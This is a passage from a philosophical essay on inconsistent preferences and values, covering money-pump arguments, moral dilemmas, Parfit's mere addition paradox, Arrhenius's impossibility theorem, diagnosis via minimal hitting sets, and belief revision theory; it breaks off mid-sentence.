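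A commenter on Thornley's post answered with a short theorem. If an agent puts a price on every possible swap, and no round trip ever costs it money overall, then it cannot be willing to pay to swap A for B, pay again to swap B for C, and return from C to A without compensation, because that round trip would cost it money. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles. The commenter also acknowledged that an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences. Gustafsson's argument against cycles does not assume completeness, so the job-seeker cannot use incomplete preferences as a defence.

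The usual money pump also doesn't apply to every failure of transitivity. Mongin points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012) that it covers only cycles of strict preference, so it doesn't affect a coffee drinker who is indifferent between neighbouring cups in a series but prefers the first to the last. Gustafsson (2010) tried to extend the argument to such a person by using bets on the options, designed so that the person's preferences among the bets would form a cycle. Mongin objects that this may fail if the person's preferences among the options depend on the events that decide the bets. For example, a climber may care which of three mountains he climbs only if he is moderately fit, because all three would be dull if he were very fit and horrendous if he were unfit. If the bets depend on his fitness, his preferences among them don't form a cycle.

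### Whether the loss counts as a loss

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?*, questions whether an inconsistent agent has any reason to regard the lost money as bad. The job-seeker lost her $50 through three swaps, and she regarded each of them as an improvement. Her preferences include both of the following:

- A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A
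- A ≻ A−

The chain seems to favour A−, but the direct comparison favours A. The post asks why she should change her preferences because of the loss while ignoring the improvements that led to it.

According to the post, a small inconsistency can also spread. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and either $1 or $2. They would swap one apple for $2 and then swap the $2 for two apples. By repeating such swaps, they could turn two apples into four, or four into two, so they seem to treat all these amounts as equally good. From this position, they could equally call it an improvement to become more consistent or less consistent.

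One reply to the post points out that people can compare their present position with the one they held three steps ago. The job-seeker would see that she has the same hours, the same work and less money. She prefers more money when nothing else differs, so she can recognize the loss without a consistent ranking of all the jobs.

The chain also gives her less support than it seems to. She needs transitivity to conclude from A− ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A that A− is an improvement on A. If she rejects transitivity, she can say that each swap was an improvement, but not that the swaps together were. Her only direct judgement about the overall result is that it was a loss.

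It does not follow that she should care more about the $50 than about the preferences that cost her the money. The same reply on LessWrong suggests that a person who stops her preferences from working against each other can satisfy all of them better. Carlsmith disagrees, because her preference for C over A is about a choice between those two jobs, not a wish for as much of C as possible. Any repair will go against one of her three preferences, and she may care more about that preference than about the fee.

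### Whether some cycles are correct

Some philosophers have argued that the options themselves can give a reasonable person cyclic preferences. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), Warren Quinn imagines a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move down. Every step seems worth taking, since it brings him a lot of money and no noticeable increase in pain. Yet the highest settings are so painful that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

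Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), considers a similar series that runs from torture to a mild annoyance. Each step makes the pain slightly milder but much longer, which seems worse. But a mild annoyance of any length seems better than torture. To explain this, Temkin argues that the factors relevant to comparing two options can depend on which options they are. Duration matters a great deal when two pains are similar in intensity, but not when one is torture and the other is trivial. If so, "better than" itself may not be transitive, and someone whose preferences form a cycle could be judging every pair correctly.

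Gustafsson's pump works on a cycle of any length, so it would also work on the self-torturer, unless he can keep to a plan. Quinn's own solution is such a plan, in which the man chooses a reasonable stopping point in advance and stops there. This requires him to refuse a step he prefers to take, so the solution depends on whether resolute choice is rational.

We can also doubt that each step is painless. Gustafsson notes that someone who cannot taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two may still be able to tell them apart indirectly, because only the cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three. Similarly, only the higher of two neighbouring settings may feel different from 0. A step between two such settings does some harm, but the man could still think that $10,000 outweighs it.

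Another reply is that some apparent cycles come from describing the options too crudely. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. The cycle disappears if we treat staying at home out of cowardice as a different option from simply staying at home.

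Carlsmith worries that defenders of transitivity could explain away any counterexample by redescribing the outcomes. He imagines someone who prefers a moderately happy child to no child, and no child to a very happy child who needs an expensive operation. If she had the moderately happy child and the operation were available, she would feel obliged to pay for it, and would prefer to. As she learns whether the operation is available and whether she is already pregnant, she might pay to become pregnant, pay for the operation, and then pay to avoid the pregnancy. It is not clear that this would be irrational. We can remove the cycle by counting a neglected obligation as part of the outcome, but if we may always redescribe outcomes like this, transitivity rules nothing out.

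Gustafsson answers by treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. This gives transitivity some content again, but it requires a judgement about what people may rationally care about. That judgement comes from outside people's own standards, which were supposed to be the only basis for criticism in the argument from inconsistency. The difficulty does not arise for the job-seeker, because nothing she cares about in a job depends on which other job is on offer.

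Cycles also cause trouble for someone who never makes a series of trades. Carlsmith shows this with lotteries over four kinds of fruit, and we can construct a similar case with the three jobs. A die decides which job each of two tickets gives her:

| Die | Ticket X | Ticket Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | B |
| 3 or 4 | B | C |
| 5 or 6 | C | A |

Whatever number comes up, she prefers the job from ticket X, so it seems she should prefer ticket X. But both tickets give her a one-in-three chance of each job, so it seems she should be indifferent between them. A plan cannot help, because she makes only one choice. To keep her cycle, she has to reject one of these ways of judging tickets, though both seem very plausible. Carlsmith expects people who accept cycles to face many conflicts like this, but leaves open whether the conflicts make less sense than the cycles do.

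### Where the pump can stop

If the job-seeker accepts that her cycle is a defect, she can protect herself from the recruiter by reversing any one of her three preferences. In the original series of swaps, if she came to prefer A to C, she would refuse the first swap and keep A. If she came to prefer C to B, she would stop after the first swap and keep C. If she came to prefer B to A, she would refuse to pay for the return to A and keep B.

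The threat of losing money gives her no reason to choose one of these changes over another, because each saves her the same $50. It also doesn't matter that she began with job A, since the recruiter could have run the same scheme starting from B or C.

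## Moral conflicts: which are inconsistencies and which are not

A cycle of preferences is an inconsistency if we accept transitivity. Many moral conflicts are not inconsistencies, because the person could have honoured every commitment if events had gone differently.

Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, gives the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at 7pm and another at a distant gym at the same time. She has to break a promise, but only because of the times and places involved. If one friend had asked for 10pm, she could have kept both promises. By contrast, someone who thinks that he ought to avoid all blood sports and that he ought to go foxhunting could never do both, because foxhunting is a blood sport.

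The foxhunter example comes from *Ethical Consistency*, a 1965 essay by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams set it aside, doubting that such cases raised interesting questions of their own. He wanted to understand conflicts like Mary's, in which circumstances rather than logic prevent a person from meeting both obligations.

### What happens to the losing side

Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. Suppose a woman believes that her brother is in Rome today and that she saw him in Oslo an hour ago. Once she notices that these beliefs cannot both be true, she will become less sure of at least one of them. But if she wants to stay in her chair and also wants a drink from the kitchen, noticing the conflict doesn't make her want either thing less.

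Williams thought obligations resemble desires in this respect. Mary may decide to go to the airport because the friend there would otherwise be stranded, but this does not mean she never had an obligation to the friend at the gym. She can reasonably regret letting him down and feel she owes him something for it, even if she is sure she made the right choice.

Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why someone should regret not acting on a reason that other reasons have defeated. A traveller who takes the faster of two trains has no cause to regret not taking the slower one, although its lower fare was a reason to take it. One possible answer is that Mary's promise gave her friend a claim on her that she did not meet. This would explain her regret, but not regret in conflicts where nobody has such a claim.

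Some moral conflicts look at first like the foxhunter's. In Greek legend, a seer tells Agamemnon, commander of the expedition against Troy, that he must sacrifice his daughter to a goddess who is delaying his fleet. He ought to kill her as a commander, but as a father he ought not to. He cannot both kill her and not kill her in any possible world. Williams therefore redescribed the conflict: Agamemnon ought to further the expedition, and he ought to refrain from killing his daughter. He could do both if no goddess were delaying the fleet.

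Beirlaen defends this way of redescribing conflicts. He thinks it would fail only if a moral code or an authority both ordered and forbade the same act without giving further considerations on either side. So to tell whether a conflict is an inconsistency, we have to examine the commitments that produced the two verdicts.

### A test for consistent principles

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed a test for whether moral rules are consistent in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains, she counted a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can always obey all of them, and inconsistent otherwise.

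Defence lawyers, for example, must keep their clients' disclosures secret but also be candid with the court, which includes reporting a client's perjury. These duties often conflict, but in a world where clients never lied under oath, lawyers could fulfil both. Greenspan (1983) illustrates Marcus's view with a doctor who has two patients equally in need of his attention and can save only one. Marcus claims that the doctor ought to save each patient, not that he is unsure which one he ought to save. The moral code behind both obligations is still consistent.

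On this view, a dilemma does not show that anyone's principles are mistaken. Marcus thought people should arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer dilemmas arise. For instance, a hospital could employ a second doctor.

Marcus's test can pass conditional rules that conflict with each other. "If a guest arrives, offer wine" and "If a guest arrives, do not offer wine" pass together, because nobody could break either rule in a world without guests. But a host who accepted both would surely have inconsistent principles. A stricter test requires a possible situation in which all the rules apply and someone can follow them all. The host's rules fail this test, but the commitments of Mary, the lawyer and the doctor still pass.

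### Whether morality can require the impossible

Many philosophers, including Kant, Mill and Ross, have assumed that an adequate moral theory would never leave a person with obligations that conflict in this way. A complete morality should settle what a person ought to do in any situation, and a theory that requires the doctor to do two incompatible things does not. Consistency in Marcus's sense is not enough to meet this standard, because it requires only that he could fulfill both obligations in some possible world, even if he can't in the actual one.

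There are also logical arguments against dilemmas. Let O(A) mean that the doctor ought to save the first patient and O(B) that he ought to save the second. These claims do not contradict each other, even if he cannot save both. But they lead to a contradiction if we add two principles:

- Agglomeration: if a person ought to do A and ought to do B, then the person ought to do both A and B.
- "Ought" implies "can": if a person ought to do something, then the person can do it.

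By agglomeration, the doctor ought to save both patients. But he cannot save both, and ought implies can, so it is not true that he ought to save both.

Williams kept the principle that "ought" implies "can" and rejected agglomeration. He pointed out that people in a conflict think they ought to do each of the two things, not that they ought to do both. Beirlaen replies that we need agglomeration for ordinary moral reasoning. Suppose Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and ought not to fight because he is a pacifist. We naturally conclude that he ought to perform alternative service, which requires combining the two obligations. Beirlaen therefore suggests combining obligations only when the person can fulfil both. This allows the conclusion about Smith and avoids the contradiction about the doctor.

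A second argument uses different principles:

- Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- If a person ought to do A, and doing A makes B unavoidable, then the person ought to do B.

The doctor cannot save both patients. Since he ought to save the second, he ought not to save the first. But he also ought to save the first, so saving the first is both obligatory and forbidden.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the better argument, because its principles have a stronger claim to be true by definition. Defenders of dilemmas usually reject the principle about unavoidable results. Beirlaen's proposal relies on a narrower version, which covers only what follows from an obligation by logic alone. This version does not produce the contradiction, because the doctor's circumstances, not logic, stop him from saving both patients. Defenders of dilemmas still need a reason other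 than the dilemmas themselves to reject the broader principle. Otherwise, each side is merely denying what the other assumes.

People who deny that moral dilemmas exist usually say that the doctor has a single obligation, to save one patient or the other. This seems natural in similar cases. If two strangers are drowning and a swimmer can reach only one, few people would say that she does wrong no matter which one she saves. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) also denies that choosing among equally needy people is a dilemma, provided that none of them has a particular claim to help.

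This reply seems to work less well for the choice in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will die, and says he will have both killed if she refuses. Defenders of dilemmas argue that she would rightly feel guilty whichever child she saved, and that only someone who has done wrong can rightly feel guilty, so she does wrong either way.

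Opponents answer that the appropriate feeling may be regret, which does not imply wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain intensely, but she has done nothing wrong. If we insist that Sophie should feel guilt and not just regret, we are already assuming that she did wrong. Guilt can also be understandable in someone who is not at fault, such as a careful driver who kills a child whose sled slides under his car. Sophie's feelings therefore don't settle the dispute.

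We don't need to settle this dispute to use the argument from inconsistency. If Williams and Marcus are right, Mary has two obligations and no mistake to correct. If their opponents are right, she cannot be obliged, all things considered, to keep both appointments, so if she judged that she was obliged to keep each one, she has to withdraw one of those judgments. But she can still care about promises as much as before. Ross held that other considerations can override any moral rule in particular circumstances, so he could say that both promises counted and that one counted for more. Mary would have to revise a principle only if she believed both that people must keep every promise, whatever happens, and that morality never requires the impossible.

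### The mere addition paradox

A clearer example of inconsistent moral commitments comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Derek Parfit presented the mere addition paradox in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). We can illustrate it with three populations. Each person's welfare is a number, and anyone above zero has a life worth living.

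| Population | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 at 100 and 1,000 at 50 | 150,000 | 75 |
| B | 2,000 at 80 | 160,000 | 80 |

Many people find all three of these judgements plausible:

- A+ is no worse than A. It contains extra people whose lives are well worth living, and their existence harms nobody.
- B is better than A+. It has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality.
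- B is worse than A. Everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A, and having more people does not seem to make up for this.

If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then by transitivity A is better than A+. This contradicts the first judgement, that A+ is no worse than A. Luckier circumstances would have helped Mary, but they would not remove this contradiction, because the judgements compare the populations themselves and do not depend on what anyone can do.

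If we respond by accepting that B is better than A, we can repeat the reasoning. Suppose we add 2,000 people at 40 to B, and then compare the result with 4,000 people at 64. The population with equal welfare again has a higher total and a higher average. Each round doubles the population and reduces welfare per person by a fifth. After 20 rounds, counting from A, there are more than a billion people, each with a welfare of about 1.15. If every round is an improvement, this population is better than A.

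Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any large population with very good lives, some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. He found it unacceptable, and many philosophers agree. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* notes that it has been surprisingly difficult to find a theory that avoids this conclusion without other counterintuitive implications.

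### Arrhenius's theorem

One way out of Parfit's paradox is to deny that adding people with good lives never makes a population worse. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, observed that this principle is controversial and that Parfit's paradox and later results all relied on some version of it. He has since tried to derive a contradiction from conditions that are harder to reject. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) uses five:

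- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, then the first is better.
- Non-extreme priority: for some number of people, it is at least as good for them to have excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living as it is for one other person to be slightly better off.
- Non-elitism: it is at least as good to make one person slightly worse off if this raises enough worse-off people to the same level as that person.
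- Weak non-sadism: there is some number of people with bad lives such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding them.
- Weak quality addition: for any existing population, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of very bad lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the very bad ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

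Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations can satisfy all five conditions if "at least as good as" is transitive. The proof constructs four populations:

- P has a number of excellent lives and some bad ones.
- Q has the same excellent lives and an enormous number of lives barely worth living.
- R is the same size as Q, but all its members have lives barely worth living.
- S is the same size as R, and everyone in it is equally well off and slightly better off than anyone in R.

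He then uses the conditions to compare them:

| Comparison | Conditions used |
|---|---|
| Q is at least as good as P | Weak non-sadism |
| R is at least as good as Q | Non-elitism, applied repeatedly |
| S is better than R | Egalitarian dominance |
| P is at least as good as S | Non-extreme priority and weak quality addition |

By transitivity, the first three rows imply that S is better than P, which contradicts the last row. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives shorter proofs of Arrhenius's theorems and corrects an apparent problem in the sixth.

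Arrhenius concludes that "necessarily at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false". His proof does not identify which one.

Some philosophers doubt that "better than" is transitive. Arrhenius replies that he can restate his theorems as claims about what people ought to choose, without using transitivity. The restated theorems describe a situation in which every available choice is wrong. Sophie's predicament looks similar, but she could have protected both children if the guard had not interfered. In Arrhenius's version, the principles themselves create the conflict whenever all the relevant populations are available. Marcus's test could still count these principles as consistent, since there are possible worlds in which nobody faces such a choice. The principles fail the stricter test, because nobody can follow them all in a situation where they all apply.

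### Which judgement to give up

Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that formal proofs have shown that nobody can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without rejecting some other principle. Philosophers who defend the main theories disagree about which one to reject.

| View | Ranking, best first | Judgement rejected | Condition rejected |
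|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | B, A+, A | B is worse than A | Weak quality addition |
| Average welfare | A, B, A+ | A+ is no worse than A | Weak non-sadism |
| Critical level of 70 | A, B, A+ | A+ is no worse than A | Weak non-sadism |

On a critical-level view, adding a person makes the outcome better only if that person's welfare is above a certain level. If the level is 70, we subtract 70 from each person's welfare and add up the results. This gives 30,000 for A, 10,000 for A+ and 20,000 for B.

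Philosophers proposed such views to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but critics object that they may imply a "Sadistic Conclusion" (Subramanian 2023, *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two ‘Despotic’ Conclusions in Population Ethics*). With a critical level of 70, adding ten people at 50 lowers the outcome's value by 200, while adding one person at −10 lowers it by only 80. On this view, it would therefore be better to add one person whose life is bad than ten people whose lives are well worth living.

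Other philosophers have argued for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, and Arrhenius lists Mackie, Hare, Tännsjö and Ryberg among them. But accepting it is not enough to escape his theorem. Weak quality addition rules out a worse result, which he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It says that for any population with excellent lives and any number of people with terrible lives, a population made up of those people and enough others whose lives are barely worth living would be better than the first. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion but rejects this one, because they think suffering matters more than happiness, would still have to give up one of the other four conditions.

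Knutsson disagrees that population ethics has no satisfactory theory. He argues that Arrhenius's theorems seem to show this only to people who think one person's happiness can counterbalance another's suffering. Someone who denied that it can could reject non-extreme priority, since that condition allows excellent lives for some people to outweigh slightly worse suffering for someone else. Some philosophers question the structure of welfare that the proofs assume. They deny that a finite number of slight reductions in welfare could turn an excellent life into a terrible one. If they are right, conditions about slight differences may be much less plausible.

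*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, because other features of the theory matter too. They also agree that the conclusion gives us no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, even though many plausible principles imply it. They do not take a position on whether the conclusion is true.

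Their reasons differ. Some distrust the intuition that the conclusion is repugnant, because people cannot easily grasp very large numbers and may mistake lives barely worth living for bad ones. Others read the impossibility theorems as strong arguments for the conclusion. Still others doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough for us to evaluate the conclusion, or think that a theory that implies it might never recommend anything repugnant in practice. Zuber and colleagues also note that Parfit later called his own earlier reasoning a mistake, writing that "we cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible".

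Some readers of *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), an Effective Altruism Forum post about the statement, complained that it appealed to authority and offered no new arguments. Dean Spears, one of the signatories, replied that it took a substantive position. The statement shows that serious researchers are willing to give up the judgement that Parfit treated as fixed. But it is weak evidence that this judgement is the false one, because the signatories themselves disagree about that.

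### Value pluralism and incomparability

Value pluralists think there are several fundamental values that we cannot reduce to a single one. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who defended this view in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), argued that people have to choose between ultimate ends and sacrifice some for others. He later added that a world containing every good thing is not conceivable.

A pluralist's values are not inconsistent just because no possible world would fully realise them all. She can care about both liberty and equality without thinking that there should be as much of each as possible. She expects to have to trade one for the other, and she makes no mistake when she does. Her values are inconsistent, however, if she makes incompatible judgements about how they compare.

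Comparisons between values may also have no answer. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* describes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that dilemmas can arise because we cannot always compare different sources of value. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some options that seem incomparable are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. For example, two careers may be on a par if neither seems better and a small pay rise in one would not make it the better choice. Incomplete preferences are not inconsistent, and on either view a person should not assume that further thought will complete them.

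In the mere addition paradox, someone who says that A and B are incomparable or on a par can consistently hold that A+ is no worse than A and that B is better than A+. But she still has to give up her judgement that B is worse than A.

In return, she could avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Even if each population in the series is incomparable with the one before it, it doesn't follow that the population after 20 rounds is incomparable with A. She could judge each population to be no worse than the one before it, but still judge the last one to be worse than A.

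Appealing to other values, such as justice or beauty, does not remove the conflict either, because we can compare populations that are equally good in those respects. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* argues that the Repugnant Conclusion is a problem for any theory on which welfare matters when all else is equal. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, also considers how to extend an earlier theorem to theories that include values besides welfare.

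Arrhenius's 2011 theorem already allows for incomparable populations, since it does not assume that one of any two populations must be at least as good as the other. A pluralist could not escape the contradiction by weakening "at least as good as" to "not worse than" in only one row of the proof. If she weakened only the row about P and Q, for instance, the other three rows would still imply that Q is worse than P. She would have to weaken at least two rows, and so deny two comparisons that seemed plausible when she considered them separately.

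## Why an inconsistency does not say which value to give up

Suppose a person holds three commitments, each either right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations. A proof that the commitments cannot all be right rules out only one of these. In the other seven, each commitment is right three times and wrong four times, so the proof counts equally against all three. With n commitments, such a proof rules out one of 2ⁿ combinations. Arrhenius's theorem about populations combines five conditions with transitivity, so it rules out one of 64.

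### Four ways out of the job-seeker's cycle

The job-seeker prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She can turn this cycle into a ranking by reversing any one of the three preferences.

| Preference she reverses | New ranking, best first | Criterion that gives the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | Pay |
| A over B | B, C, A | Free time |
| B over C | C, A, B | Meaning |

Each repair has the same effect as letting one criterion decide the whole ranking. If she reverses her preference for C over A, for example, she lets pay override free time and meaning. The cycle is no evidence that she should have given pay more weight than free time.

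If she gives up only one preference, she must reverse it to be consistent. For example, if she stops preferring C to A but still prefers A to B and B to C, transitivity requires her to prefer A to C. To avoid reversing any preference, she would have to suspend at least two of them or become indifferent among all three jobs.

Her fourth option is to reject transitivity and keep all three preferences. She would remain open to the recruiter's trades, and she would still need a way to choose when all three jobs are on offer. But the inconsistency itself does not rule this option out, because transitivity is one more commitment she could give up.

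### Several conflicts at once

A person with many values may have several overlapping conflicts. We can describe these using minimal inconsistent sets. A minimal inconsistent set is a set of commitments that cannot all be correct, but if we removed any one, the rest could be. The job-seeker's three preferences and transitivity form such a set.

Computer scientists use the same notion to find faults in machines. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, considers a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, but both outputs are wrong. Given how the gates are wired, X1 and X2 cannot both be working, and X1, A2 and O1 cannot all be working.

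A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict. It is minimal if every member is needed for this. Reiter defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the observations, and he proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets. For the circuit, these are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}.

We can build a moral example with the same structure by adding a fourth claim to Carlsmith's three about the drowning child:

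- a: Letting a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit is wrong.
- b: Buying such a suit instead of paying to save a distant child is permissible.
- c: There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.
- d: A nearby child's need gives a person a stronger reason to help than a distant child's need does.

The minimal inconsistent sets are {a, b, c} and {c, d}. To find the repairs, we choose one claim from each set in every possible way. This gives {c}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}. Giving up c resolves both conflicts, so we can discard the larger sets that contain it. Three minimal repairs remain:

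| Give up | Keep | What the person now believes |
|---|---|---|
| c | a, b, d | People must save the nearby child but may buy the suit |
| a and d | b, c | People may buy the suit, and may let the nearby child drown to save one |
| b and d | a, c | People must save the nearby child, and must give the money instead of buying the suit |

Giving up c would preserve the other three claims, but the smallest repair may not be the right one. Reiter prefers diagnoses with a single fault because engineers normally expect a machine's components to fail independently, which makes one failure more likely than two. Moral commitments may not be independent. Claims b and d are both convenient for well-off people who live far from the poor, so if self-interest has distorted one of them, it has probably distorted the other.

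The size of a repair also depends on how we count commitments. Suppose someone combines a and d into one principle that nearby children have a special claim to help, strong enough to make it wrong to let one drown for the sake of a suit. This principle conflicts directly with c, and giving up either would restore consistency. The two repairs are now the same size, although the person's moral views have not changed.

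A technician can choose between diagnoses by taking another measurement. In the faulty circuit, gate X1 should output 1. If a probe shows 0, then X1 is faulty, and that fault alone explains all the observations. If the probe shows 1, the two diagnoses involving X2 remain. But further measurements don't always narrow the possibilities. Reiter describes another device with four diagnoses, each of which implies that one component outputs either 4 or 6. If the measured output is 5, all four are ruled out, and four new diagnoses replace them, each with three faulty components.

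Someone with conflicting values can consider further cases, which is the closest thing to taking a measurement. Reiter's method treats observations as fixed and looks for faults only among the components, but a verdict about a new moral case is another commitment that may itself be mistaken. It can add to the conflicts as well as to the person's evidence.

### How far probability helps

An inconsistency limits how confident a person can be, on average, in the conflicting commitments. If n commitments cannot all be right, at least one is wrong, so the expected number of wrong commitments is at least 1. That expected number is the sum of the commitments' chances of being wrong, so their average chance of being wrong is at least 1/n.

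The chances of error for the three claims a, b and c must add up to at least 100%, or an average of at least one in three. A person therefore cannot reasonably be 90% sure of each claim, because the chances of error would add up to only 30%. But each claim could have a one-in-three chance of error, or one could have a 98% chance and the others 1% each.

Earlier confidence can help choose between these distributions. Suppose that before noticing the conflict, the person thought each of the three claims had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one was wrong was then 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. After learning that at least one is wrong, the person should raise the chance of error for each claim to 0.1/0.271, or about 37%. If the person had instead given one claim a 1% chance of error and the other two 10%, the new figures would be about 5%, 50% and 50%.

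In both calculations, we divide every claim's chance of error by the same number, the probability before the conflict was found that at least one claim was wrong. This holds even if the errors are not independent. A claim that was ten times as likely to be wrong as another is still ten times as likely. Finding a single conflict should therefore make the person less confident in every claim involved, but it does not change which one they should suspect most.

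Overlapping conflicts can change which claims are most suspect, because an error in a claim that belongs to several conflicts could explain them all. Suppose each of the four claims about the children had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Given both conflicts, the chance that c is wrong is about 85%. But if b and d come from the same source, so that they are either both right or both wrong, that chance falls to about 53%. The case for giving up c is strong only if the errors are independent.

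These calculations assume that values can be right or wrong. If a preference is only a relative desire, it cannot be false. We could instead ask how likely the person would be to give it up after full reflection. The bound still applies if reflection would certainly leave the person consistent. But the order in which someone considers the arguments might affect which preference they abandon, and the probability would then depend on that order.

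### Keeping beliefs that cannot all be true

A person with inconsistent values may not need to give any of them up. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in his book. Readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, so he says in the preface that this one must contain mistakes too. The preface and the rest of the book cannot all be true, yet the author seems sensible. Makinson quotes the mathematician R. L. Wilder, who thanked his colleagues in a preface and took responsibility for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein".

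If a book contains 300 statements, and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 5%. The author has good reason to believe each statement and also that at least one is false. If the preface says that the book contains a mistake, deleting the preface would make the book consistent, but it would remove a claim that is about 95% likely to be true and leave any mistakes in place. Deleting one of the 300 statements at random would usually remove a true one.

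In 1965 Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set is not, so the author must change his beliefs if he wants a rational set. Makinson admitted that this consequence was perhaps unwelcome. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he later accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, and proposed criteria for deciding when someone may reasonably keep them.

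The later view seems more plausible for the author, who has no good reason to withdraw any particular statement. It may also apply to someone who accepts a hundred moral principles and suspects that a few are wrong. For a hundred principles, the bound of 1/n requires an average chance of error of only 1%. The person can also usually rely on one or two principles at a time.

The job-seeker's conflict is much smaller. If she accepts transitivity, at least one of her three preferences is wrong, so their average chance of being wrong is at least a third. Once she has all three offers, she also can't rely on only one or two of the preferences at a time.

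### What belief revision theory leaves open

Makinson also helped to develop a general theory of how to change beliefs, in a 1985 paper with the legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón and the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. The AGM theory, named after their initials, describes how an ideally logical person could remove a belief, or add one that conflicts with their existing beliefs, without giving up more than necessary.

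Withdrawing a belief may require other changes, because the remaining beliefs may still imply it. The AGM method considers every set of the person's beliefs that does not imply the unwanted one but would if any of their other beliefs were added. A selection function then picks one or more of these sets, and the person keeps the beliefs that all the selected sets share. To add a new belief, the person first uses this method to withdraw any belief that contradicts it.

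We can apply a simplified version to the job-seeker, assuming that she keeps transitivity. The largest consistent parts of her preferences are the three pairs:

- A over B, and B over C
- B over C, and C over A
- C over A, and A over B

Selecting one pair of preferences produces one of the three repairs, since transitivity then determines how she should rank the two jobs in the third preference. A more even-handed procedure would select all three pairs and keep only the preferences they share. Since no preference is in all three pairs, this would remove the cycle but leave her with no ranking at all.

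Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed postulates for withdrawing a belief, one of which is that the withdrawal should add no new beliefs. They proved that the methods satisfying their basic postulates are exactly those that some selection function can produce. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore make different repairs and both satisfy the postulates.

Gärdenfors and Makinson later described this choice by ranking beliefs according to how reluctant a person is to give them up, a ranking they called epistemic entrenchment. For the claims about the children, someone who is most reluctant to give up c, and then a, will keep those two and give up b and d. Someone who is most reluctant to give up d will give up c, and can then keep a and b.

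The theory limits how beliefs can be ranked. For example, no belief can be more entrenched than something it implies, because anyone who gives up the implication must also give up the belief. The ranking must also be transitive, so someone who tried to rank their values this way could find a new cycle among their priorities. But many rankings meet these conditions, and a person needs some further basis for choosing among them, such as greater confidence in particular cases than in general principles.

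### Rules that forbid a combination

Some philosophers think that rationality favours one way of resolving an inconsistency. This would make premise 4 of the argument from inconsistency misleading, because a person's standards might include a rule about which attitude to change. By contrast, John Broome's best-known position is that many requirements of rationality have "wide scope", meaning they forbid a combination of attitudes without specifying which one to drop.

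The usual example is someone who believes that she ought to do something but does not intend to do it. There are two ways to state the requirement she violates:

- Narrow scope: if she believes that she ought to do it, then rationality requires her to intend to do it.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if she believes that she ought to do it, she intends to do it.

On the narrow-scope view, if she has the belief, rationality requires her to form the intention, while on the wide-scope view she can either form the intention or give up the belief. The usual objection to the narrow-scope view is that the belief may itself be irrational. If wishful thinking has convinced her that she ought to spend her savings on lottery tickets, it is implausible that rationality requires her to intend to buy them.

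We can state transitivity in the same two ways. A wide-scope version forbids the job-seeker's cycle and lets her escape by reversing any one preference. A narrow-scope version takes two of her preferences as given and tells her what the third must be:

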